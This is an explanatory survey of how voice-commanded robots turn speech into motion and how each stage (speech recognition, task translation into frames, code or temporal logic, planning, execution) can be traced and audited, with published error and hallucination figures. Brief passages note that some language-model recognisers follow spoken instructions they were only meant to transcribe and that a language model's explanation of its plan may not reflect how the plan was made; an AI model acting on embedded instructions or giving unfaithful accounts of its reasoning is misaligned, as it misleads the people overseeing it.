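# Auditing voice-commanded robots: how spoken instructions become motion, and how each step can be inspected, logged and checked

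## How a spoken command becomes a robot's motion, and what it means to audit it

A voice-commanded robot takes spoken instructions and carries them out by moving. Surgeons have steered camera arms by voice since the 1990s, and laboratories now build robot arms that accept ordinary sentences about objects nobody listed in advance. Several stages of software turn the sentence into movement. In current systems, some or all of these stages are handled by neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from training examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that a physical body makes it more important to understand why an AI system acts as it does, and give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly changes lanes. For a robot arm, the question is often more mundane, such as why it put something in the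 wrong place.

### From sound to motion

A person might tell a robot arm in a kitchen, "Put the cup on the tray, not on the stove."

A microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers, which the speech recogniser converts into text, called the transcript. Speech recognisers make mistakes, and here losing the word "not" would turn a prohibition into something like a second destination.

The next component turns the transcript into a task, meaning a statement of what should be true at the end and what must not happen on the way. Some systems write the task down as an intermediate representation, a readable form between the words and the motion, such as a structured command, a short program or a logical formula. For the kitchen order, it could be On(cup, tray) with a ban on On(cup, stove). The system must also ground the words in the task, which means linking "cup" to a particular object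 that the robot perceives. Grounding uses the camera as well as the transcript, so it can fail even when the language part is correct. For example, the formula can correctly name a cup while the coordinates attached to it belong to the sugar bowl.

A planner then works out a sequence of actions, such as reach, grip, lift, carry, lower and let go. The policy maps what the robot senses, and its instruction, to the next movements. If the planner has already computed the whole path, there is little left for a policy to do. Finally, the motor controller receives target positions or speeds for the joints and drives the motors to meet them.

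### Separate components or one network

Engineers build this chain in two quite different ways. In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a system of each kind on the same instructions. Both systems took typed text, so neither had a speech step.

Their own system, TiPToP, consists of separate components. It photographs the scene once. A vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text, then returns labelled boxes around the objects and a goal in symbols. For "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", the goal is for the right-hand packet to be on the right-hand tray and the left-hand packet on the left-hand tray. A planner lists candidate sequences of picks and places and discards those that cannot work. In this scene, it rejected every sequence that reached straight for the left packet, because a soda can blocked the grip, and chose a longer one that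 moved the can first. It then computed a complete timed path, which a controller followed to within 5 millimetres.

The competing system was π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It runs 15 times a second, and each time it outputs joint speeds for the next 15 steps, about one second of motion. In Shen and colleagues' setup, it produces no readable output between the instruction and the joint speeds.

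Separate components make a robot easier to inspect, but they also have drawbacks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a set of experiments on an industrial arm, says that modular systems are easier to interpret and control but usually handle only predefined tasks and take much engineering to adapt. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes two more drawbacks, the delay and upkeep that come with many interdependent models, planners and robot-specific interfaces.

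Two comparisons suggest that a readable chain is not necessarily an accurate one. TiPToP succeeded in 98 of 165 trials against 55 for the VLA, although the VLA did better on the simplest tasks (27 of 40 against 22). Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested other systems in *GeoMind*, a simulated benchmark of spatial instructions, and there the best single network succeeded in 26.4 per cent of runs, against 4.0 to 16.9 per cent for the modular agents. The two results come from different tasks and different rob.software, so they do not settle which design works better.

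A readable step can also be too limited to express the whole order. TiPToP expresses a goal as a list of relations that should all hold at the end, and it originally supported only On(a, b). This can express the first half of "Put the cup on the tray, not on the stove", but not the second half if it means that the cup must never stand on the stove. A cup that rests on the stove for ten seconds and then goes to the tray still satisfies On(cup, tray). An inspector who reads the goal can at least see that the second half of the order is missing.

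### What an audit examines

Here, auditing a robot means checking whether it did what it was told and permitted to do and, if not, finding the step at which it went wrong. The auditor is independent of the system being audited, and may be an engineer, an accident investigator or a separate program. Auditors work mainly from the trace, the time-ordered record of what each step received and produced during one command.

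Suppose the cup ends up on the stove. Five sequences of events could have led to this, and an auditor with a full trace can tell which one occurred by finding the first wrong record.

| Step at fault | What the trace shows |
|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | The recording contains "not"; the transcript lacks it |
| Task | The transcript is right; the formula reads On(cup, stove) |
| Grounding | The formula is right; the label "tray" sits on the image of the stove |
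| Plan | The labels are right; the plan parks the cup on the stove to free the gripper |
| Policy or motor controller | The plan is right; the arm stops short and lets go over the stove |

With a single network, the three middle rows are empty. The auditor has the recording, the transcript, the camera images and the joint commands, and must infer the rest.

People easily confuse verification with validation. Verification is checking whether a system meets its written specification, while validation is checking whether the specification is what people wanted. If the specification reads "never release the cup above the stove", an engineer can verify that the arm complies, but the arm may still swing a plastic cup low over a lit burner, which the speaker would probably have objected to. Verification would not reveal this problem, because the fault is in the specification.

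What an inspection can do depends on when it happens. Before the movement, a person or a program can read the transcript, the goal and the plan, and refuse them with no consequence except delay. TiPToP allows this because it computes the whole path before the arm moves, and perception and planning already took between 7 and about 20 seconds on the scenes that Shen and colleagues timed. A VLA that commits to one second of motion at a time has no complete plan to refuse. During the movement, a runtime monitor, a component that watches the robot and raises an alarm or stops it, has only fractions of a second to act. After the movement, there is time to inspect everything, but it is too late to stop the robot from putting the cup on the stove.

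The later checks are still needed after a plan has been approved. TiPToP moves "open-loop", without observing the scene again once it has started. If the cup slips from the gripper, the arm carries on empty, even though the recorded plan is still correct. Only sensor data from the movement would show the slip.

### Why a success rate does not locate an error

Developers mostly report how often a robot completes its task. That number says little about the steps. Suppose that the speech recogniser handles 97 commands in 100 correctly, the task step 95, the planner 96 and the execution 90, that these errors strike independently, and that any one of them spoils the run. The share of good runs is then

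0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80.

Each step's success rate looks respectable, but one command in five fails. Someone who knows only the overall rate of 80 per cent cannot work out the rates of the four steps, because four steps at 94.5 per cent each would give the same result, and so would three perfect steps and one at 80. The separate rates matter a good deal when choosing what to repair, since a flawless speech recogniser would raise the overall rate to 82 per cent, while flawless execution would raise it to 88.

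Neither assumption quite holds. A cluttered worktop makes the cup harder both to find and to grip, so errors tend to occur on the same runs. With the same four figures, the overall success rate could be as high as 90 per cent if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and would be 78 per cent if they never coincided. Some errors also don't change the outcome. If the transcript drops the whole phrase "not on the stove", the cup still goes to the tray and the run counts as a success, so the missing prohibition shows up in the trace but not in the score.

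When separate components handle each step, people can count the failures each one causes. Shen and colleagues ran 173 further trials on their own robot and traced each of the 55 failures to a component. Bad grips caused 31, faulty reconstruction of the objects' shapes caused 13, the vision-language model that interprets the sentence caused 6 (about one in nine), and the planner caused 5. The developers made these attributions themselves, on one laboratory's set-up, and the commands were typed, so speech errors could not occur.

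With a single network, researchers have to intervene instead. Wang and colleagues point out that overall success does not distinguish a grounding error from a failure of execution, and they tried to separate the two for π0.5, a VLA from the same family as the one above. They kept the network, tasks and success criterion fixed and changed only the cue, naming the target object outright and marking it visually. Success rose from 11.3 to 39.2 per cent, so picking out the right object was evidently a large part of the trouble. But about 61 per cent of runs still failed, and Wang and colleagues leave open how much of the problem lies in execution and how much in the way they connected the network to the simulated arm. A scripted controller given the true target positions succeeded in 99.3 per cent of runs, so the tasks were feasible. Because the experiment yields only an estimate over many runs,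 an auditor cannot use it to determine which error put a particular cup on a stove.

### How the readable steps came and went

The earliest well-known program of this kind, now known as SHRDLU, moved toy blocks with a simulated arm on a display screen. Winograd (1971) described it in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. People typed to it; Winograd mentions the technical difficulty of voice and did not attempt it. The program handled unclear wording in different ways. When told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box, it printed which block it took "it" to mean and carried out the order. When a question about things "on top of" green cubes had two equally good readings, it asked the person to choose. When told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three, it replied that it did not understand which one was meant, and did nothing.

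The program could also explain its actions. In Winograd's sample dialogue, a person asks why it had picked up a small green pyramid, and then keeps asking why. Each reply gives the next higher goal: to get rid of it, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to build the stack, and finally "because you asked me to". The program read these answers off the same stored tree of goals and subgoals that had produced the movements. Winograd remarks that it kept a record of what it had done but not of how the person had worded the request, a gap that an auditor would notice. There were also no perception errors, because the program held the position of every block as given data.

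Voice control reached operating theatres in the 1990s with AESOP, an arm that holds the camera during keyhole surgery. According to *The history of robotic surgery and its evolution*, the first model was approved in 1994 and used pedals, and a voice-controlled version followed two years later. *Speech interface for an automated endoscopic system*, a patent application from 1994, describes how a spoken command moves the arm. A phrase recogniser matches the surgeon's speech with stored words. A processor then compares those words with a library of commands and checks their order against a small grammar. The word "AESOP" has to come first, followed by a word such as "move" or "save" and then, for instance, a direction. The arm moves only when the words complete a path through the grammar, although "stop" can work without "AESOP" before it. The system can also repeat the recognised command through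 a speaker or on the monitor, so the surgeon can immediately check whether it was recognised correctly.

This chain is much shorter than SHRDLU's, with no reasoning to explain, and an inspector could in principle write out every command the arm would accept. Allaf, Jackman and Schulam reported in *Laparoscopic visual field* (1998) that voice was more accurate than the foot pedal, but slower. The short list also limited what surgeons could ask for. *Robotic Endoscope Control Via Autonomous Instrument Tracking* (2022) describes a "semantic gap" between surgeons and camera holders that accept only up, down, left, right and zoom, whereas a human assistant would understand a request to zoom in on the last suture.

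Large language models, networks trained on large amounts of text, closed much of that gap from 2022 onwards. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces the sequence, in which SayCan used a language model as a robot's high-level planner and Code as Policies used one to write robot programs. The plan stayed readable, perhaps more so than before, because it was now in English or code, but the process that produced it was no longer readable. SHRDLU answered "why?" by looking up the structure that had driven the arm, whereas a language model generates new text in response to the same question, with no guarantee that the text describes how the plan was produced.

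In 2023 RT-2 removed the plan as well. It treats robot movements as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. Li and colleagues call it a critical inflection point because it adapted vision-language training directly to robot control. Many VLAs have followed. By default, an auditor can inspect only such a model's input and the series of numbers it outputs for the joints.

Some builders have since put readable steps back. *RoboInter* (2026) offers the same planning model in three arrangements. The first uses the planner's network only to improve how the movement network interprets images and text, and produces no readable plan. The second trains a single network to write out intermediate representations and movements together. The third keeps the planner and executor as separate modules, and the executor works from whatever the planner wrote, so an auditor who opens the record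 sees the executor's actual input. In the second arrangement, the auditor sees text produced alongside the movement but cannot tell from reading it whether it influenced the movement.

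## Speech recognition and what its errors look like in the record

The transcript is usually the first part of a trace that a person can read. Some of its errors are obvious, but others produce a plausible sentence, and an auditor can find those only by going back to the audio.

### How a recogniser produces text

Much of the research on recogniser errors concerns Whisper, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, describe its two parts. An encoder turns the sound into rows of numbers. A decoder then produces text one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. At each step the decoder assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, using both the encoded sound and the text it has already produced. A formula called softmax turns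 these scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

The earlier text influences each new token, so the decoder's output tends to be fluent. This also means the decoder can continue with a plausible sentence when the recording contains no speech to support it.

The simplest way to get a transcript is to take the most probable token at every step. Many recognisers instead use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts, extends each of them and ranks them by total score. Suppose someone says "Put the cup on the tray, not on the stove", and after "tray" the decoder gives "on" a probability of 0.50 and "not" 0.45. The simple method picks "on" and loses the prohibition. Beam search keeps both versions, and the one with "not" may still score higher if the rest of the sentence fits it better. An auditor who has the lower-scoring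 version, called an alternative transcript, can see that the recogniser nearly produced a different order.

A recogniser can supply other useful data, which is lost if the developer saves only the final text. Word-level confidence is a number between 0 and 1 for each word, often the average probability of its tokens. Timestamps give the start and end of each word, so an auditor can find it in the recording. Whisper also calculates a no-speech probability and by default discards its text when that exceeds 0.6. All of this takes little space. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) reports needing about 12 kilobytes for the scores and ranks of 150 tokens.

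Some recent systems have no separate recogniser. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted arm that sends the sound straight to a language model, which outputs a structured command and also writes a transcript for the log. This design is meant to avoid recognition errors on short commands. But because the command does not depend on a finished transcript, a correct transcript in the log is weaker evidence that the model interpreted the sound correctly.

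### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate, calculated against a transcript that a person has made or checked:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Word error rate does not measure how much an error changes the meaning of an instruction. "Put the cup on the tray, not on the stove" has ten words. If the recogniser drops "not", the word error rate is 10 per cent, but the part about the stove is reversed. If it outputs "Put a cup on a tray, not on a stove", the rate is 30 per cent, but the instruction means the same thing in a kitchen with only one cup, one tray and one stove.

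The word error rate can exceed 100 per cent, because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic*, recorded ten older Dutch adults talking to a chatbot. When one of them answered "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), a version of Whisper transcribed it as ten Dutch words thanking the viewer for watching. That is two substitutions and eight insertions against two spoken words, an error rate of 500 per cent. The rate also depends on scoring conventions. The best recogniser in that test scored 12 per cent when capitals, punctuation and fillers such as "uh" counted, and 6 per cent when they did not.

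Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, measured how far word error rate can mislead. They added noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations between doctors and patients, transcribed them with Whisper and had a language model write structured medical notes from the transcripts, varying only the noise. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but it nearly doubled the share of notes that a second language model rated unsafe, using facts that physicians had checked. One transcript omitted the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash". Even without added noise, about 19 per cent of the consultations contained at least one medical finding whose negation differed between the human and machine transcripts, though each recording runs to more than ten minutes and a robot command lasts seconds. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues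 (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked clinicians to label the consequences of recognition errors and found that the labels correlated poorly with word error rate and the other common metrics they tried.

The same approach would suit robots. A test could count errors separately for the words that change a task, such as negations, numbers, directions and the names of objects.

### Text that nobody spoke

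Recognition errors differ in how closely the text matches the original sound. In a mishearing, the text sounds like what the person said, as when "the sky" becomes "this guy". A deletion leaves out spoken words. Looping repeats a word or phrase, sometimes many times. A hallucination is text, often fluent, with no basis in the sound. According to *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026), recognisers built around a large language model also sometimes translate speech instead of transcribing it, or follow an instruction they should have transcribed.

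Hallucination is easiest to measure on recordings without speech, where any text is wrong. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper on 301,317 such files, including street sounds, animals, artificial noise and silence. It produced text for 40.3 per cent of them, and 9.1 per cent of those outputs looped. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of the outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth, probably because the training data included video subtitles. In a smaller test, Whisper produced text for 52 per cent of one-second clips, 12 per cent of ten-second clips and 62 per cent of thirty-second clips.

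Newer recognisers have the same fault. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, collected 1,000 difficult clips of noise and very faint speech. Three recent systems, Qwen3-ASR, Fun-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25 to 29 per cent of the clips that held no transcribable speech. The paper's own model, trained to estimate how unreliable the sound is, did so for 4.5 per cent. Hallucinations are much rarer on ordinary speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports them in 0.014 per cent of English samples for four recent recognisers, one of them from the Qwen3-ASR family, and in at most 0.4 per cent of samples that mix two languages. Most of what a robot hears while listening all day in a kitchen is not speech, so the noise figures are probably more relevant.

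Engineers can tackle the problem before, inside or after the recogniser. A voice activity detector, a small separate model, removes stretches without speech before the audio reaches the recogniser. When Barański and colleagues padded correctly transcribed speech with noise, Whisper's word error rate rose to 105 per cent. A good detector reduced it to 8 per cent. Without a detector, deleting loops and a list of known false phrases from the finished text reduced it to 17 per cent. Using both measures reduced it to 6.5 per cent. The list can only catch phrases that somebody has already collected.

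Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder instead. They compared its internal activity on noise clips that Whisper turned into text with its activity on clips that Whisper correctly rejected, then removed the components that differed most during transcription. When applied only where Whisper already gave some sign that there was no speech, this cut hallucinations from 31.3 to 3.7 per cent of clips, averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds. However, with the largest model, it also raised the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings from 4.1 to 6.2 per cent and rejected 2.9 per cent of those recordings as silence. A voice activity detector allowed slightly more false text on the same noise collections (5.2 per cent of clips, against 4.1 per cent with the changed decoder, for the largest model) but rejected no real speech. On these figures the detector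 looks like the better choice for a robot, although someone calling from across a room is harder to detect than an audiobook reader.

Retraining involves a similar compromise. In *AURA* (2026), longer training reduced Whisper's hallucination rate on urban sounds from 4.4 to 0.9 per cent but raised its word error rate on clear speech from 2.05 to 4.40 per cent. Hallucination rates mean little without the settings used to measure them. *AURA* reports a rate of 89 per cent for the untreated model on these sounds after normalising the text, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, who count only output that passes Whisper's no-speech filter, report 76 per cent for the same model.

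Real speech can also trigger hallucinations. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people listen to 3,611 short segments of company earnings calls and mark every invented phrase in the output of seven recognisers. Depending on the recogniser, 21 to 44 per cent of transcripts contained one. The team chose segments on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates should not be expected in normal use. The more important finding for an auditor is that some transcripts with invented phrases were almost entirely correct, with word error rates as low as 6.25 per cent, or one wrong word in sixteen.

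### Whose speech the recogniser gets wrong

A recogniser can have a low average error rate across many speakers and still fail the people who most need the robot. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) tested four recognisers on eight public datasets chosen with robot users in mind. The table gives the lowest and highest word error rate among the four.

| Difficulty | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
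|---|---|---|
| Accent | 5.9 | 10.5 |
| Specialised vocabulary | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| Spontaneous speech | 17.6 | 24.4 |
| Noise | 19.1 | 31.2 |
| Children and older speakers | 47.7 | 148.0 |
| Speech impairment | 86.1 | 258.5 |

One dataset dominates the last two rows. It contains recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate, often saying a single syllable or word, and the recognisers' error rates on it were between 170 and 668 per cent, mostly because of hallucination. On recordings from people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, the rates were 26 to 32 per cent, which is still high for people who might well use an assistive arm. The categories also overlap, so the table cannot separate the effect of noise, say, from that of age.

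Pekarek Rosin and colleagues point out that short utterances are particularly prone to hallucination, which is a problem for robot commands because they are short. Sometimes a recogniser misidentified the language and output Arabic or Korean characters, an error that is at least easy to see in a log.

Adapting a speech recogniser to its intended users does not necessarily make it more accurate. In van Dijk and colleagues' test, a version of Whisper adapted to older Dutch speakers had a word error rate of 14 per cent, against 6 per cent for the best general model. But the sample was only eleven minutes of speech, and the test may have favoured the general model, because one of the researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting that model's output.

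### Why a wrong transcript can look right

A log might contain the command "Put the cup on the tray, then on the stove", which is grammatical and which a robot could carry out. If the speaker said "not" instead of "then", only the recording, or perhaps an alternative transcript, would reveal the mistake. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, call such output "plausible-but-wrong" and suggest that its readability may make reviewers less vigilant. Automatic detection is not reliable enough to replace listening. The best detector in the *HALAS* tests found 58.5 per cent of Whisper's hallucinated transcripts, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

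A recogniser's confidence scores can be a poor guide to its errors in heavy noise. If the scores are calibrated, words given 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a medium-sized Whisper model at 29 levels of noise and found its confidence reasonably calibrated in quiet and moderate noise. Once the noise had at least about three times the power of the speech, 11 per cent of all tokens were wrong despite a confidence of 0.7 or more. That figure could be higher in practice, because they had first removed obvious hallucinations. Lowering the confidence of suspicious tokens reduced the 11 per cent to 6.6 per cent.

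Confidence scores can also be well calibrated and still do a poor job of separating wrong tokens from correct ones. Even with little noise, a cut-off that rejected three-quarters of the wrong tokens would also have rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. If each word is one token and rejections are independent, that cut-off would flag at least one word in 94 per cent of perfectly transcribed ten-word commands (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and users would soon stop using a robot that queried each one.

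Beam search adds a bias in the other direction. If a token was the second most probable at its step, its probability cannot exceed one half, even when it is correct and belongs to the transcript the search selects. Jia and Van hamme trained a very small model to correct for this, using each token's score, its rank and the scores around it. On recordings of English read aloud, the model reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst-calibrated group of tokens from 20.0 to 4.5 percentage points.

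A deleted word gets no confidence score, which is why Jia and Van hamme excluded deletions from their experiments. If the recognizer drops "not" and outputs "Put the cup on the tray, on the stove", every word in the transcript could have high confidence even though part of the order is reversed. A low score on the word after the gap could hint at the deletion, but only if the decoder had evaluated another continuation.

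Huang and colleagues offer a more promising remedy, a small Whisper model trained to output a placeholder when it cannot determine what someone said. Their training examples included placeholders where the original transcript had missed words. Ideally the transcript here would read "Put the cup on the tray, [unclear] on the stove", which a robot can refuse to act on. They scored each transcript by its correct words minus its errors, subtracting about half as much for a placeholder as for a wrong word, a weight they derived from listeners' preferences. On clear audiobooks the score rose from 0.860 to 0.881, whereas simply replacing low-confidence words with placeholders reached only 0.865. They did not test robot commands or report how often the model marked a missing negation.

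### Whether the operator gave the command

An accurate transcript can still be of the wrong person's speech. Xiao and Cossovich note that the arm's microphone picks up caregivers' speech as easily as the user's. Their system waits for a wake phrase, "Hey Rudi", before it sends any sound to the language model, which should then ignore remarks addressed to somebody else. In a test of 60 utterances, 20 of them ambiguous or not meant for the robot, the system handled 55 correctly. One of the researchers spoke all 60, so the test is weak evidence of how well the system handles other voices.

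A wake phrase shows that someone addressed the robot, but not who. A speaker-identification model can compare the voice with a sample from the operator and produce a similarity score. A strict threshold for that score will sometimes lock out an operator with a cold, while a loose one may admit the operator's sibling. Several microphones can help the robot distinguish the operator from a television, because they let it estimate where the sound is coming from. Someone may also deliberately play recorded or altered sound to the robot, and a voice match alone will not always detect this.

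*Voice Agents* (2026) observes that recognising a speaker in a shared space does not establish whether that person may give a particular command. A trace should therefore record separately whether the wake phrase occurred, whose voice the system identified and with what score, and which commands that person was allowed to give.

Overlapping voices cause errors even when the right person is speaking. When Jiang and colleagues added background speech at about one-thirtieth of the consultation's audio power, the share of unsafe notes rose from 13.6 to 66.9 per cent. A television in the next room could plausibly have a similar effect on a spoken command.

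### Reading the command back

A robot can repeat what it recognised, as AESOP could, and wait for the speaker to confirm it before moving. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) proposes a selective version for drones. High-confidence commands run at once, medium-confidence ones need confirmation, and for low-confidence ones the system asks the speaker to clarify. Critical commands, such as aborting a mission, need confirmation however high the confidence. Recognisers are often confidently wrong, so this rule is sensible, but it would be a poor one for stopping an arm near someone's face. Xiao and Cossovich let "stop" bypass the language model, and their arm halted in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds.

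A confirmed read-back shows an auditor that a person heard the robot's version of the order and accepted it before the robot moved, which no score can show. If the read-back included "not on the stove" and the cup still ended up there, the fault probably lies in a step after speech recognition.

A speaker's confirmation does not prove that the transcript is correct, however. A busy speaker may not notice one missing short word when the robot repeats an order. The answer also passes through a recogniser. On the *HALAS* recordings, all seven recognisers hallucinated "okay" and "yeah", and six also hallucinated "yes", so background noise could produce a confirmation that nobody gave. A less common word is safer. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) acts only on commands that end in "execute", although it releases its emergency stop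 when it recognises "okay", which seems a risky choice. Even when the speaker has approved the words, grounding can still fail, so if an order is ambiguous, the robot needs to ask what it means rather than repeat it.

The main drawback of a read-back is the delay. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, reading back ten words takes four seconds. The reply takes perhaps another second, and van Dijk and colleagues' laptop needed between 1.4 and 3.4 seconds per utterance with the two most accurate versions of Whisper. The total is roughly six to eight seconds. TiPToP could fit most of the read-back into its planning time, but a VLA has no such pause, so the speaker would notice the whole delay. Without a read-back, a correction may come only after the arm has started moving, and the trace then needs the times of each utterance and each movement to show which came first.

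## Turning a transcript into a task that a person or a program can read

Even when a transcript is correct, another component has to rewrite it as a task before a planner can act on an instruction such as "Put the cup on the tray, not on the stove". Developers choose the form of that task in advance, and any part of the instruction that does not fit the form is lost.

### Frames, tool calls, programs and trees

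An action frame is the name of an action with labelled slots for the details. The kitchen order could become PUT, with "cup" in the object slot and "tray" in the destination slot. A person can read this, and a program can check that the robot has a PUT action and that no required slot is empty. The frame can include the ban on the stove only if it has a slot for places to avoid.

If the speaker leaves out a detail that the command needs, the system has to supply it. In *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation*, Pollini, Guterres and colleagues (2025) sent transcripts to ChatGPT, which returned a "move" or "rotate" command with its parameters for a simulated wheeled robot. Their prompt told the model to use default values for missing information. The finished command doesn't show whether the operator asked for a particular speed or the model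 supplied it, so an auditor has to check the transcript unless the developers label the defaults.

A structured tool call puts similar content into a stricter format. Developers give the language model a list of functions, with the type and permitted range of each argument, and the model outputs something like put(object="cup", destination="tray", avoid="stove"). A program can then reject a function that does not exist, an unknown destination or a speed above the limit, but it cannot check whether the speaker meant the tray. Words such as "gently" are lost if no argument corresponds to them.

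Program code can express conditions and loops, so it can handle "put every cup on the tray unless it is full", but an auditor needs to know how to program to read it. In *T³ Planner* (2025), Li and Zhao had a language model write Python controllers for a simulated robot. A Python interpreter first rejected code with syntax errors. Each remaining controller then had to steer the robot through test cases annotated by experts, and the model had to rewrite it if the path broke a rule. Such tests cover only the cases that somebody included, and no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it will ever make the robot put a cup on the stove. Code can also omit the reason for what it does, so if a program never sends the robot near the stove, a reader cannot tell whether the speaker prohibited it.

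A behaviour tree arranges checks and actions in branches, which the robot runs through repeatedly during the task. A "sequence" branch carries out its parts in order and stops at the first failure, while a "fallback" branch tries alternatives until one works. An auditor can read what the robot should do when a grip fails, which a simple frame does not show. A program can check that every action and sensor check in the tree exists. However, the ban on the stove may become several checks in different branches, and the auditor has to notice if one is missing.

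### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time, and it can express a prohibition once for the whole task. Its basic units are atomic propositions, which are statements such as on(cup, stove) that are true or false at each moment. The symbols ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and") combine them. "Next" (○) requires something at the following moment, and "until" (U) requires one thing to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. Two more operators follow from these:

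◇A = true U A ("eventually A": A holds at some moment)

□A = ¬◇¬A ("always A": A holds at every moment)

The kitchen order becomes

◇ on(cup, tray) ∧ □ ¬on(cup, stove)

or, in words, "eventually on the tray, and always not on the stove". A cup that rests on the stove on its way to the tray satisfies the first half and violates the second.

An auditor needs some training to read such a formula, but programs can do more with it than with the other forms. They can check its syntax, test whether any sequence of events could satisfy it, and check a plan against it before the robot moves. They can also tell whether two formulas are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same sequences satisfy both, so different wordings of one task do not count as errors.

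The logic has no built-in way to express force, distance or seconds. Li and Zhao used a related logic, signal temporal logic, which can express orders such as "complete the process in less than 30 seconds". Developers can also add propositions for particular needs. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, gave a mine rover clock propositions for deadlines of 30, 60 and 120 seconds so that it could leave a blasting zone in time. A rover with only these three clocks cannot represent an order to leave within 45 seconds.

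### How translators avoid malformed formulas

Most users cannot write temporal logic, so developers train or prompt language models to translate instructions for them. A common first step replaces the names of objects and actions with numbered placeholders, so the translator does not have to learn every possible name. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) found that a general language model could alter the sentence during this step, in one case dropping the word "eventually". The paper's method instead trains a small model to give each word a number, which leaves the sentence intact. The model must also give the word "it" the same number as the object the word refers to.

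A second model then writes the formula one token at a time. Without constraints, it could leave a bracket open or put two operators where only one can go. English and colleagues use the grammar of the logic to list the tokens that may come next, and set the score of every other token to minus infinity, so that softmax gives it a probability of zero. After "□ ¬", for example, the model may choose a proposition or an opening bracket but not "∧". The grammar permits between 1 and 20 tokens at each step, compared with a vocabulary of 32,182 in an earlier translator of the same type.

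Schön and colleagues translate orders with a classifier that chooses answers to fixed questions instead of generating text. For the kitchen order, the questions could be whether the robot must bring about some state (yes), which one (cup on tray), whether it must avoid one (yes), and which (cup on stove). Ordinary software then inserts the answers into templates such as ◇A and □¬B. A second version handles orders with conditions inside conditions, such as a rule that whenever the robot visits a certain street, it must stay out of a parking lot until it has reached a certain house. Here the classifier chooses the symbol for each open position, starting from the outermost operator. Each operator automatically opens the right number of positions for its arguments, so every result is well formed. Because the answers are separate, an auditor could see which question the classifier got wrong.

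### How often the translation is right

Schön and colleagues tested translators on three sets of instructions and counted a formula as correct if it was equivalent to the reference formula. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas.

| Translator | Errands with numbered places and objects (678 instructions) | Nested formulas of unfamiliar shape (1,992) | Mine rover commands (599) |
|---|---|---|---|
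| Question-answering classifier | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model trained for the task | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |

Even the best translator got about one in eleven errands and one in four nested instructions wrong. The two large models ran only once each, and GPT-6 Astra ran with low reasoning effort, so small differences between them mean little. The rover commands may also be easier than real speech, because a language model wrote them by paraphrasing generated commands.

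The classifier can fail because its templates cannot express the intended formula or because it selects the wrong answers. On the errands, the templates could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, or 99.4 per cent. One of the four they could not express was a ban on being at house 4 while picking up bottle 2, though they could express a ban on either alone. The classifier was right on about 80.5 per cent of the formulas its templates could express, so its overall accuracy was about 0.994 × 0.805 ≈ 0.80, and nearly all of its errors came from wrong selections.

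Translation is much more accurate when the sentences resemble the training data. With 2,000 training examples, a translator built by English and colleagues was right on 99.1 to 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test examples from each of three datasets. When they left one dataset out of training and tested on it, accuracy was 63.2, 41.1 or 21.2 per cent, depending on the dataset. The drop probably overstates the effect of unfamiliar wording, since the models in that second test scored only 48 to 73 per cent even on datasets they had trained on. The high scores may also overstate the translator's ability, because one dataset has 2,130 sentences but only 39 distinct formulas, so a translator can do well on it by learning to recognise a short list.

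AutoTAMP is a planner that uses a language model to translate instructions into signal temporal logic. Li and Zhao reran it with GPT-4o as the translator and attributed most of its failures to translation errors.

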